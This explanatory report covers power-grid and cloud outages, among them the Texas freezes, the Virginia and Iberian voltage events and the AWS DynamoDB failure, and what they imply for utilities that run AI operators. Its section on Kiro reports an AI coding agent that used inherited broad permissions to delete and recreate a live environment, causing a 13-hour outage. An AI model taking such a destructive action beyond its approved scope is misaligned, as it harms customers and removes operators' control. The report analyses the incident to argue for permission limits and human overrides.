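Earlier recommendations on preparing for winter had achieved little by the time the storm hit. More than 40% of the plant owners and operators questioned in Texas and MISO South said they had not adopted specific recommendations from the 2011 report or from NERC's later guideline. In Texas, 26 units had no winter plan. Even among the companies that had declared to ERCOT that they were ready for winter, about 82% had at least one unit that froze. The cold also had precedent. Houston had lower temperatures in 1989, when it spent 14 days below freezing within about three weeks.

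The 2011 recommendations were voluntary, and owners had to pay to follow them. After the 2021 outages, FERC and NERC asked for mandatory standards and a way for owners to recover what they spent on retrofits. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the outages cost the Texas economy between $80 billion and $130 billion.

### How the fleet performed in later winters

Texas passed a law in June 2021 that required power plants and the gas facilities that supply them to prepare for extreme weather. A state rule in October gave plant owners until 1 December to take the first measures, such as wind breaks and enclosures for vulnerable sensors. By spring 2026, ERCOT inspectors had made 4,588 visits to power plants and transmission sites. *2026 Summer Weatherization Workshop* (Kezell, 2026) compares the storms since 2021. The table shows peak outages at plants that ERCOT can call on at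 will, which excludes wind and solar.

| Storm | Severity score | Share of capacity out |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 2,886.5 | 33.1% |
| Landon, February 2022 | 323.5 | 12.6% |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 763 | 18.6% |
| Heather, January 2024 | 1,200 | 10.5% |
| Enzo, January 2025 | 475 | 9.9% |
| Kingston, February 2025 | 466.5 | 7.7% |
| Fern, January 2026 | 722 | 7.1% |

Kezell, who runs ERCOT's inspection programme, credits the reforms for the improvement. The best evidence for this is that the share of capacity out of service fell by more than half between Elliott and Fern, two storms of nearly equal severity. But no storm since Uri has scored even half as high on severity, so nobody knows how the improved fleet would perform in a repeat of 2021.

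Demand peaked at 75,572 megawatts during Fern, well above the 2021 record (ERCOT, 2026). The grid got through without an energy emergency or systemwide outages (ERCOT, *Winter Storm Fern*, 2026), though clouds and closed schools and businesses kept demand below the forecast. Large customers also used much less power than usual. ERCOT later estimated that demand would otherwise have reached 84,558 megawatts, with oil and gas operations and cryptocurrency miners accounting for most of the difference. New batteries have helped as well. Utility Dive reported that batteries supplied 3,800 megawatts in Texas at peak times in January 2025. Winterised plants therefore explain only part of the improvement.

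Results elsewhere have been similar. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott knocked out 90,500 megawatts of generation at once on the eastern grid and led to 5,400 megawatts of load shedding in the Southeast, according to POWER Magazine. Operators ordered no load shedding in the January 2024 storms, according to FERC's *System Performance Review of the January 2024 Arctic Storms* (2024). NERC found that they needed none in January 2025 either, although outages peaked at 71,022 megawatts. In September 2026, FERC and NERC reported strong performance during that year's storms and partly credited NERC's mandatory cold-weather standards. But NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said the system had come "close to the edge".

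### Counting the reserves of an AI operator

A utility with AI operators can avoid ERCOT's mistake if it applies N-1 to causes as well as to machines. It would list what each AI operator and each backup depends on, such as the model, the cloud provider, the measurements and the login service. It would then remove one shared item at a time and count the operators and backups that still worked.

Suppose a utility needs two working AI dispatchers and has five, four of which use the same model. If dispatchers fail independently, it can lose three. But a fault that disables the shared model would leave only one. Adding ten more dispatchers that use that model would not help. Moving two of the four to a model that none of the five already uses would leave at least three working after the loss of any one model, as long as the models do not share a fault. The same calculation for Texas before that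 winter would have shown that losing about 43% of gas-fired capacity would use up the entire reserve margin.

The list must include the recovery tools and the electricity supply. Software for restarting a failed AI operator is useless if it depends on the same login service, just as a black-start unit is useless without gas. An AI operator that sheds load could disconnect the data centre or telephone network it relies on, so the utility should exempt those circuits before an emergency. The utility should also test its human operators in a drill without the AI's data feed, since so many Texas plants froze in weather their owners had declared they could withstand.

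## Virginia 2024 and Iberia 2025: automatic equipment disconnecting at once

The Texas plants stopped because cold had disabled them or cut off their fuel. In northern Virginia in July 2024 and in Spain in April 2025, automatic devices disconnected equipment to protect it from abnormal voltage, and so many acted at once that they disturbed the grid. Virginia's grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand but kept running, while Spain and Portugal lost power completely.

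### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

Data centres protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies, which switch to batteries or a spinning flywheel the moment the grid's voltage drops. The batteries or flywheel power the computers until the voltage recovers or a diesel engine starts.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs what happened at about 19:00 on 10 July 2024. A lightning arrester, which diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays opened the line's breakers within 42 milliseconds. Utilities let breakers close again automatically because many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves. The equipment at each end of this line made three attempts to reclose, mostly at different moments, and reconnected the line to the fault five times. Voltage in the area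 fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the initial fault and each reconnection.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms |

A battery system normally returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. But data-centre owners told NERC that equipment at some sites also counts the dips. Typically, after three within a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". The dips reached all the sites at the same instant, so identical counters reached three together. About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

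The utility's relays cleared every fault correctly, and the counters worked as their owners had set them. The disconnection resulted from the combination of the reclosing sequence and the counting rule. A rule of five dips in a minute, or three in 15 seconds, would not have triggered that evening.

### Too little demand

Planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large generators rather than large customers. Losing 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid with too much supply. Its frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The rise was small because the eastern grid is so large. Voltage, which is a more local problem, rose to 107% of normal.

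Voltage rises when demand falls because a power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Its capacitance produces a nearly constant amount, *Q*c, while its inductance absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. At normal voltage, the net production is roughly

$$Q = Q_c\left[1-\left(\frac{P}{P_0}\right)^2\right]$$

where *P* is the power the line carries and *P*₀ the level at which the two effects cancel. For 100 kilometres of a typical 400-kilovolt line, *Q*c is about 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and *P*₀ about 600 megawatts. If the flow falls from 600 megawatts to 300, the line goes from a net production of zero to 45 megavars, which pushes up the voltage around it.

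Operators in Virginia brought the voltage down by switching off capacitor banks, which produce reactive power. Load shedding would have made both problems worse.

The 2024 event did not endanger the grid, but larger ones followed. According to PJM, about another 1,500 megawatts disconnected in the same area in February 2025. On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service, and data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup. This first wave was a correlated failure with one external cause. The voltage then rose, which caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect and started a cascade. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, slightly less than the two waves together, perhaps because some load had already returned. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes.

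### What NERC has asked of large loads

NERC's standards did not apply to data centres in 2024, so NERC began by sending alerts to the utilities and grid operators that serve them. It issued recommendations in 2025, but according to EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, the responses showed that these organisations generally lacked adequate processes for such loads. In May 2026 NERC raised the alert to its highest level, with seven "essential actions" that cover how utilities model, study, test and monitor large computing loads. Recipients had to answer 33 questions by 3 August. They faced no penalty for not carrying out the actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

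On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft that passed NERC's final ballot in October would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

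This first set of standards leaves out ride-through, the requirement to stay connected during brief disturbances. PJM expects NERC to add it in 2027, three years after the Virginia event. In Texas, ERCOT's ride-through rules for large loads took effect sooner, on 1 August 2026.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the Iberian blackout. The table combines times and figures from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

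| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate 0.63 times a second, driven by power electronics in southern Spain | |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Slower oscillation between distant parts of the European grid | |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output; small wind and solar units cut output or disconnect | About 500 MW and 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
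| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France open | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses | |

Operators had responded to the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The panel judged that the measures were effective against the oscillations, but EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) argues that they treated the symptoms without addressing the underlying cause.

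The oscillations had also pulled the voltage down at times, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. When the voltage began to climb at 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Operators had little more than a minute to connect the rest by hand. EPRI counted over a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, mostly on reactors and lines.

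### Why each disconnection raised the voltage

Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. For example, a plant that produces 100 megawatts at a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 20 megavars. If it disconnects, the grid loses that absorption when it is most needed. The lines that carried the plant's power also become more lightly loaded, so they produce more reactive power. Both effects raise the voltage at the remaining plants until another disconnects.

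Conventional power plants were supposed to counteract this, but several large ones supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules set no standard for how quickly plants should respond and no financial penalty for falling short.

Spain also left almost no margin between the highest voltage it allowed on the grid and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grid at or below 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435. Its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so some could disconnect at the top of the permitted range without breaking the rules.

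The panel found that some owners had broken the rules by setting overvoltage protection to trip below the required limits, or to act instantly instead of waiting for a short spike to pass. The Granada transformer disconnected when its high-voltage side was at only 417.9 kilovolts, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Such a transformer links the main grid to a 220-kilovolt network, where the voltage can be too high even when the main grid looks normal. EPRI noted that many renewable plants share a substation owned by another company, so a single protective device can disconnect several of them.

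Nobody knows exactly how much of the cascade came from wrong settings. The panel could not establish why most of the last plants disconnected, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), and investigators had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but its designers had prepared for low frequency caused by a shortage of generation. When voltage is already high, disconnecting customers can raise it further. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, because the plants disconnected too quickly.

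### The dispute over responsibility

The expert panel had no mandate to assign blame, and the companies involved have blamed each other. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's grid, argued that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion" and that generators had failed to control voltage as required. *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (Bolsamania, 2026) reports that the generators' association, Aelec, accuses Red Eléctrica of running the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (power from large spinning machines) despite earlier warnings.

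EPRI's review gives the generators some support. It found that the number of plants scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of 2025, and that nobody had replaced one that became unavailable the night before. Two of the generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and supplied much of its data, and EPRI offers no opinion on fault.

According to Enlit, the government's committee found insufficient voltage control, oscillations and "apparently improper" disconnections of power plants, and ruled out a cyberattack.

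Red Eléctrica's appeal to N-1 is only partly convincing. The losses eventually went far beyond a single contingency, but the first of the three large disconnections was one transformer with 355 megawatts of generation behind it, which a grid that meets N-1 should survive. About 700 megawatts of output had already been lost in the preceding minute, which made the disconnection harder to survive, though not extraordinarily so for a country that was exporting 5,000 megawatts. The better defence is that Red Eléctrica had counted on voltage support that the generators did not deliver. If so, it was still responsible for noticing the shortfall, which had existed since long before April.

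Spain's regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings in April 2026 over a possible very serious infringement by Red Eléctrica and over 19 plants belonging to four generating companies, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout*. The CNMC stressed that breaking the rules does not by itself make a company the cause of the blackout. By October it had about fifty cases. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that it expected to close them in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last. In December it proposed the first fines, for minor infringements with a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

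### Ride-through, staggered settings and tests

Ride-through would have helped most in Virginia. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, which batteries can cover, so the sites could have returned to the grid after each one. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, supports ride-through rules but admits that they let disturbances reach further into a building and that some existing equipment cannot comply. If owners don't document what their equipment can do, their sites may be considered doubtful, and ERCOT tells planners to treat a doubtful site as lost if voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds. All six dips in 2024 would have met that condition.

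A ride-through rule needs a margin above the grid's highest operating voltage. Spain's rule had none, because it required generators to stay connected only up to a voltage at which the grid could operate. The panel recommended that Spain adopt the 420-kilovolt operating ceiling. It also wanted plants to adjust their reactive power as voltage changes and reactors to switch automatically, because keeping plants connected does not by itself stop the voltage from rising.

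Savalia also complains that data centres copied the same designs from site to site without staggering their settings. Staggering works only under certain conditions. If half the sites in Virginia had been set to disconnect at a count of four instead of three, they would have left the grid five seconds later. Generators would have had slightly more time to respond, but the grid would still have lost the same load.

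When each disconnection worsens the disturbance, the number of plants that disconnect depends on how far apart their voltage limits are. In a hypothetical grid, ten plants each raise the voltage by 1 kilovolt when they disconnect. If their limits are 2 kilovolts apart, starting at 436, the first plant disconnects at 436, the voltage rises to 437 and the cascade stops. If the limits are half a kilovolt apart, the rise to 437 disconnects two more plants, which raises the voltage to 439 and disconnects another four. The voltage then reaches 443, which disconnects the last three. But the wider spacing requires the last plant to tolerate up to 454 kilovolts, which its equipment may not withstand.

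Testing equipment as installed could have exposed the faulty settings in Spain. There had also been warnings, as overvoltage had often disconnected generators and customers before April 2025. The panel recommended that grid operators verify protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on an ordinary day. It also asked for realistic tests of black-start plants every three years, after several attempts to restart parts of Spain failed. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator has since warned that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process.

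Each data centre in Virginia would have passed a test against its own specification. Savalia mentions commissioning tests that raise and lower the voltage by 10% while the computers run, but the dips in 2024 cut it by 60% to 75% and came in a sequence. A useful test would replay the whole sequence, including the pauses between dips, and count how many sites stayed off afterwards.

### AI agents with the same thresholds

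Many AI agents with the same threshold behave as one large component, even when every agent works correctly. Suppose a utility has forty agents, each controlling a 50-megawatt battery that is supplying the grid. Each agent disconnects its battery after three abnormal readings within a minute. A contingency list would show forty separate, small losses. But one communications fault that sends all the agents three bad readings within a minute would remove 2,000 megawatts at once.

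A utility's list of shared dependencies should therefore include shared triggers. If the grid can withstand a sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts, no more than twenty of these agents should share a trigger. If the batteries are charging, the same fault removes demand instead, so planners also need to check whether the grid can withstand a sudden loss of demand. Different thresholds help only if the same event cannot cross all of them, and agents built on one model might still make the same choice.

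The problem would not be visible in the agents' own logs. Savalia points out that a switch to backup power looks like a success in a data centre's records. A utility would need a separate monitor that counts how many agents take the same action within a few seconds. The utility should also test the agents together on a simulated grid that responds to their actions, because the second wave in July 2026 began only after the first had raised the voltage. The test should continue until the agents reconnect, since forty batteries that resume charging at the same moment would add 2,000 megawatts of demand.

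## Two Amazon cloud outages in 2025: automation and an AI agent as operators

People still approve most switching plans on power grids, but cloud companies automated similar work long ago. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computers and databases in 39 regions worldwide, and its software adds, removes and reconnects machines all day without human approval. Ordinary automation of this kind caused a long outage in October 2025. Two months later, an AI agent with permission to change a live system was involved in a much smaller outage.

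### How three redundant programs emptied a record

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), whose records translate a name into the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. These records need constant updating as machines fail and capacity changes. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two kinds of program that did this work in its Northern Virginia region. A Planner monitored the machines and periodically wrote a new plan listing which machines each record should point to, and Enactors applied the plan. AWS ran three Enactors in separate groups of data centres so that updates would continue if one failed.

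On the night of 19 October they interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every record.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
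4. At about the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check it had made at the start.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every address from the record.

At 23:48 Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's address stopped getting one. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

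This was a race condition, the same kind of error that froze FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. Redundancy didn't help in either case, because FirstEnergy's backup server inherited the stalled alarm program and all three Enactors could write to the same record. If the first Enactor had simply crashed, the other two would probably have carried on. It did damage because it was slow and applied old instructions late, a kind of failure that an N-1 study would not include. A second check just before the Enactor wrote to the record would have prevented the damage. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning them on again.

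### Why recovery took another twelve hours

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | New connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 00:38 | Engineers trace the fault to DNS |
| 01:15 | Temporary fixes restore internal tools needed for the repair |
| 02:25 | Engineers restore the addresses |
| 04:14 | They limit incoming requests and begin selective restarts |
| 05:28 | New virtual machines begin to start again |
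| 06:21 | A backlog delays the network settings of new machines |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 11:23 | They begin to lift the limits on requests |
| 14:20 | AWS dates the end of the disruption |

Engineers repaired the database's addresses in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but more than four fifths of the disruption was still to come.

The longest delay began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Its management programs hold a lease on each physical server and must renew it every few minutes using the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Existing virtual machines kept running, but new ones could not start on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the management programs tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. This led to what AWS calls congestive collapse, in which renewal attempts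 timed out before they finished and the retries lengthened the queue.

In a hypothetical example, a manager can process 100 leases a second, each attempt expires after 60 seconds, and 30,000 servers are waiting. The manager finishes the first 6,000 in time. The other 24,000 attempts expire, and each of those servers adds a new one to the end of the queue. If the manager does not discard expired attempts, it spends the next four minutes processing them, and by then the new ones have expired too. It keeps running at full speed but never completes another lease. If someone empties the queue and admits 5,000 servers at a time, each batch takes 50 seconds and the whole job takes five minutes.

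AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted selected managers, which cleared the queues. Grid operators similarly reconnect customers in small blocks during a black start.

The delayed work then overloaded the next system, which sends network settings to new virtual machines, so machines started but could not communicate. Load balancers, which spread requests across many machines, run health checks and remove any machine that fails. They put new machines into service before the settings had arrived, so the checks failed, passed and failed again on sound equipment. The extra work slowed the checking system, and automatic failover then removed more capacity. Zone 3 relays acted similarly in 2003, when they disconnected sound lines because heavy load looked like a fault. Amazon's engineers restored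 all the healthy capacity by switching off automatic failover.

The failed checks also caused machines behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, to shut down. Replacements could not start, so AWS held back jobs that could wait and kept capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. This was a form of load shedding, but AWS had better options for what to cut than Texas utilities had in 2021, because software can delay a job and finish it later. AWS had cleared Lambda's backlog by 14:15.

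Regional boundaries contained most of the damage. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But a defect in Redshift, a data-analysis service, made it look up user groups in Northern Virginia, so some of its customers in every region could not run queries. AWS's support site failed over to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because the account system was returning invalid responses and the site's designers had prepared only for it to return none.

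### The dispute over Kiro

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses itself, and it can carry out changes as well as propose them. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that AWS engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China.

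A senior AWS employee told the newspaper about at least two such outages, in which engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention. According to The Decoder, the other incident involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. The Stack also reported that the employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a company statement that called AI's involvement a "coincidence". Amazon's published reply describes the interruption as brief without saying how long it lasted, and does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

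Amazon also called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports Amazon's position that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only an internal system.

Nobody outside Amazon can confirm the details of the December outage. The company wrote an internal postmortem, but AWS commits to publishing summaries only for events with broad and significant impact. The public record therefore consists of accounts from anonymous employees, some of whom doubt the company's push to use these tools, and statements from Amazon, which sells them.

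### Permissions and decisions

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Gizmodo reported that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but this time it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Kiro had those permissions too, so the usual approval did not apply. The deletion required both the broader permissions and Kiro's decision to make it, so Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up if either had been missing.

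Amazon's focus on permissions has a precedent. In its report on the 2003 blackout, NERC blamed people and organisations rather than the failed alarm program. By that reasoning, though, the engineer shares the fault with whoever allowed an agent to inherit a person's role without a separate check.

The comparison with "any developer tool" is weaker because it shows only that a person could have deleted the environment, not that a person would have. Developers often rebuild a test environment from scratch because nobody depends on it, but doing the same to a live service interrupts customers. The public record doesn't show what instructions Kiro had or whether it had any sign that the environment was live, so the outage is poor evidence about its judgement.

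If Amazon is right, a utility should be more worried. Excess permissions can go unnoticed for years because the people who hold them have no reason to use them, but an agent that tries any available way to complete a task may use them on its first day.

### What Amazon changed in 2026

In its February reply, Amazon said it had added numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that the company had not specified who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

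The argument resumed in March when Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which blocked checkout and account pages for six hours. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

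Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company described the cause as unrelated to AI, which is hard to accept when an AI tool supplied the bad advice. More usefully, Amazon admitted that its systems had allowed the error "to have broader impact than it should have".

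The confirmed changes are peer review for production access and revised internal guidance. Peer review requires staff, and Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with a greater number of urgent incidents each day.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November 2026 had different known causes, although it looked like a single event. Microsoft 365 went down on the 12th, a router upgrade at the Federal Aviation Administration led to a nationwide grounding of flights on the 13th, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) followed on the 17th. Price and Cooper (2026), in *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked*, reported the Secretary of State's assurance that nothing connected them, and FBI investigators found no malicious activity. Microsoft's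 *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes its outage to a hidden Windows defect that made servers unresponsive under load, when planned maintenance, redirected traffic and the North American peak coincided. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause, but AI had an indirect part in the NSA's outage. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed that outage to patches for flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a language behind many websites, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Clayton also told Congress that the rate of patching was rising, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, argues that companies can no longer safely wait for others to discover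 whether a patch breaks something. Hurried patching could thus become a shared cause of outages that have no direct connection, although among the November failures only the NSA's has a reported link to flaws found with AI.

### Limiting what an operator can change

The two Amazon outages are too little evidence to estimate how often AI agents cause failures. Ordinary automation caused the first. The facts of the second are disputed, and Amazon has not published how many changes Kiro made without harm. Even with that number, the estimate would be very uncertain, because a single outage is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 outages over the same period.

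A limit on what an operator can change is worth having at either end of that range, because it protects against bad decisions, software bugs and typing errors. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes an outage in February 2017 that began when an authorised employee, following an established procedure, mistyped part of a command and removed far more servers than intended. A cap on how many servers one command can remove could have contained this error, which better judgement would not have prevented. After the October 2025 outage, AWS promised a similar cap on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

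The right limit depends on the harm. A cap on the number of changes would not have prevented the DynamoDB outage, because emptying one record was enough to cause it. Preventing it required a rule about the result, such as refusing any change that leaves a live service without an address. For an agent like Kiro, the company could create a separate account that cannot delete a live environment and whose permissions do not depend on those of the engineer who starts it. Human approval, which official guidance also recommends, is a useful addition, but it works only if the reviewer notices the mistake.

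Strict limits will sometimes block a necessary repair. In October, engineers had to correct the address system by hand and switch off a safety mechanism to end the outage. People therefore need an override that the agent cannot use. The override also has to work while the service under repair is down, because AWS's engineers had to restore some of their own tools before they could finish restoring DynamoDB.

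## Whether backup AI models fail independently

A utility can keep a second AI model to take over from its AI operator or check the operator's commands. The backup's value depends on how often both models fail at once. Researchers have measured shared failures on programming tasks, exam questions and numerical estimates, but not yet in a control room.

### What a shared cause does to a spare

Reliability engineers often sum up the problem in one number, the beta factor *β*. It is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause that disables every unit at once. If two units each fail with probability *p*, they fail together with probability

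$$P_{\text{both}} = \left[(1-\beta)\,p\right]^2 + \beta p$$

The squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and *βp* covers failures with a shared cause. Suppose each unit fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both units are down 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, both are down about 0.11% of the time, about eleven times as often. Adding a third unit would lower the figure to 0.0001% if failures were independent, but only to 0.10% with the shared cause, because *βp* stays the same however many spares the utility buys.

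Engineers can estimate *β* for pumps and valves from maintenance records. Almost no such records exist for AI operators, so the best place to start is an older dispute about software.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams write their own versions of the same program without talking to each other. The versions run at the same time, and the majority result becomes the output. This should make the system very reliable if the versions fail independently.

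The best-known test of that assumption dates from 1986. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. The paper's test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such inputs if the versions had failed independently.

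Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, which were often subtle. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of *β*. An average version failed on 702 of the million inputs, and an average pair failed together on 13, so a version shared about 2% of its failures with any given partner. Independent versions would have failed together on only 0.36 inputs in a million, and the real rate was about 36 times that. With more reliable versions, the same *β* would raise the rate of joint failure above the independent rate by an even larger factor.

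These programmers had no frozen pipe in common, only a problem with some parts that were hard for everyone. Suppose one input in ten is hard, and two programs each fail on 9% of hard inputs and 0.11% of easy ones. Each fails 1% of the time overall. Even if their failures on any given input are independent, both fail on 0.08% of inputs, eight times the 0.01% that their average rates suggest. In general,

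$$P_{\text{both}} = \bar p_A\,\bar p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(p_A, p_B)$$

where *p*A and *p*B are the two programs' chances of failing on a given input, and the bars mark averages over all inputs. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this reasoning, which goes back to Eckhardt and Lee, to AI models that write and check software. The covariance can also be negative. If two methods find different inputs hard, they fail together less often than independence predicts, which is the theoretical case for a backup of a different kind.

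### What the defenders replied

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three former students criticized the experiment. They dismissed the participants as "classroom programmers", considered 200 acceptance tests too few, and argued that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. In their own study of flight-control software, they had found few identical faults.

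In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed far less often than those in the critics' earlier work. They also pointed out that the flight-control study had never tested independence statistically, and that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later ran 20 versions of another program and also rejected independence, so Knight and Leveson were clearly right on the statistical question.

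The defenders had a stronger case that the method is useful. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three versions that voted failed about 17 times less often than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600 times, but a 17-fold reduction is still useful. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, also suggests that the missile program was close to a worst case. Much of its logic combines conditions with "or", which hides an error in one condition unless all the others are false. Unrelated errors in two versions therefore tend to cause failures on the same inputs. In a later flight-control experiment with a better specification and more testing, an average trio failed about 13 times less often than a single program. In the NASA experiment, the factor was only four.

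### Copies of one model

The simplest backup is another copy of the same model, which helps if a computer breaks. But if both copies receive the same input and run without randomness, they make the same mistake, just as FirstEnergy's backup server in 2003 took over an alarm program that had already stalled. Most models choose their words partly at random, so in practice the copies differ a little.

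*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) puts numbers on this for Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. In the main data set, with 15 small models, the errors of two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906. For answers from different models it was 0.591. If *N* answers have errors with correlation *r*, their average is only as good as the average of this many independent answers:

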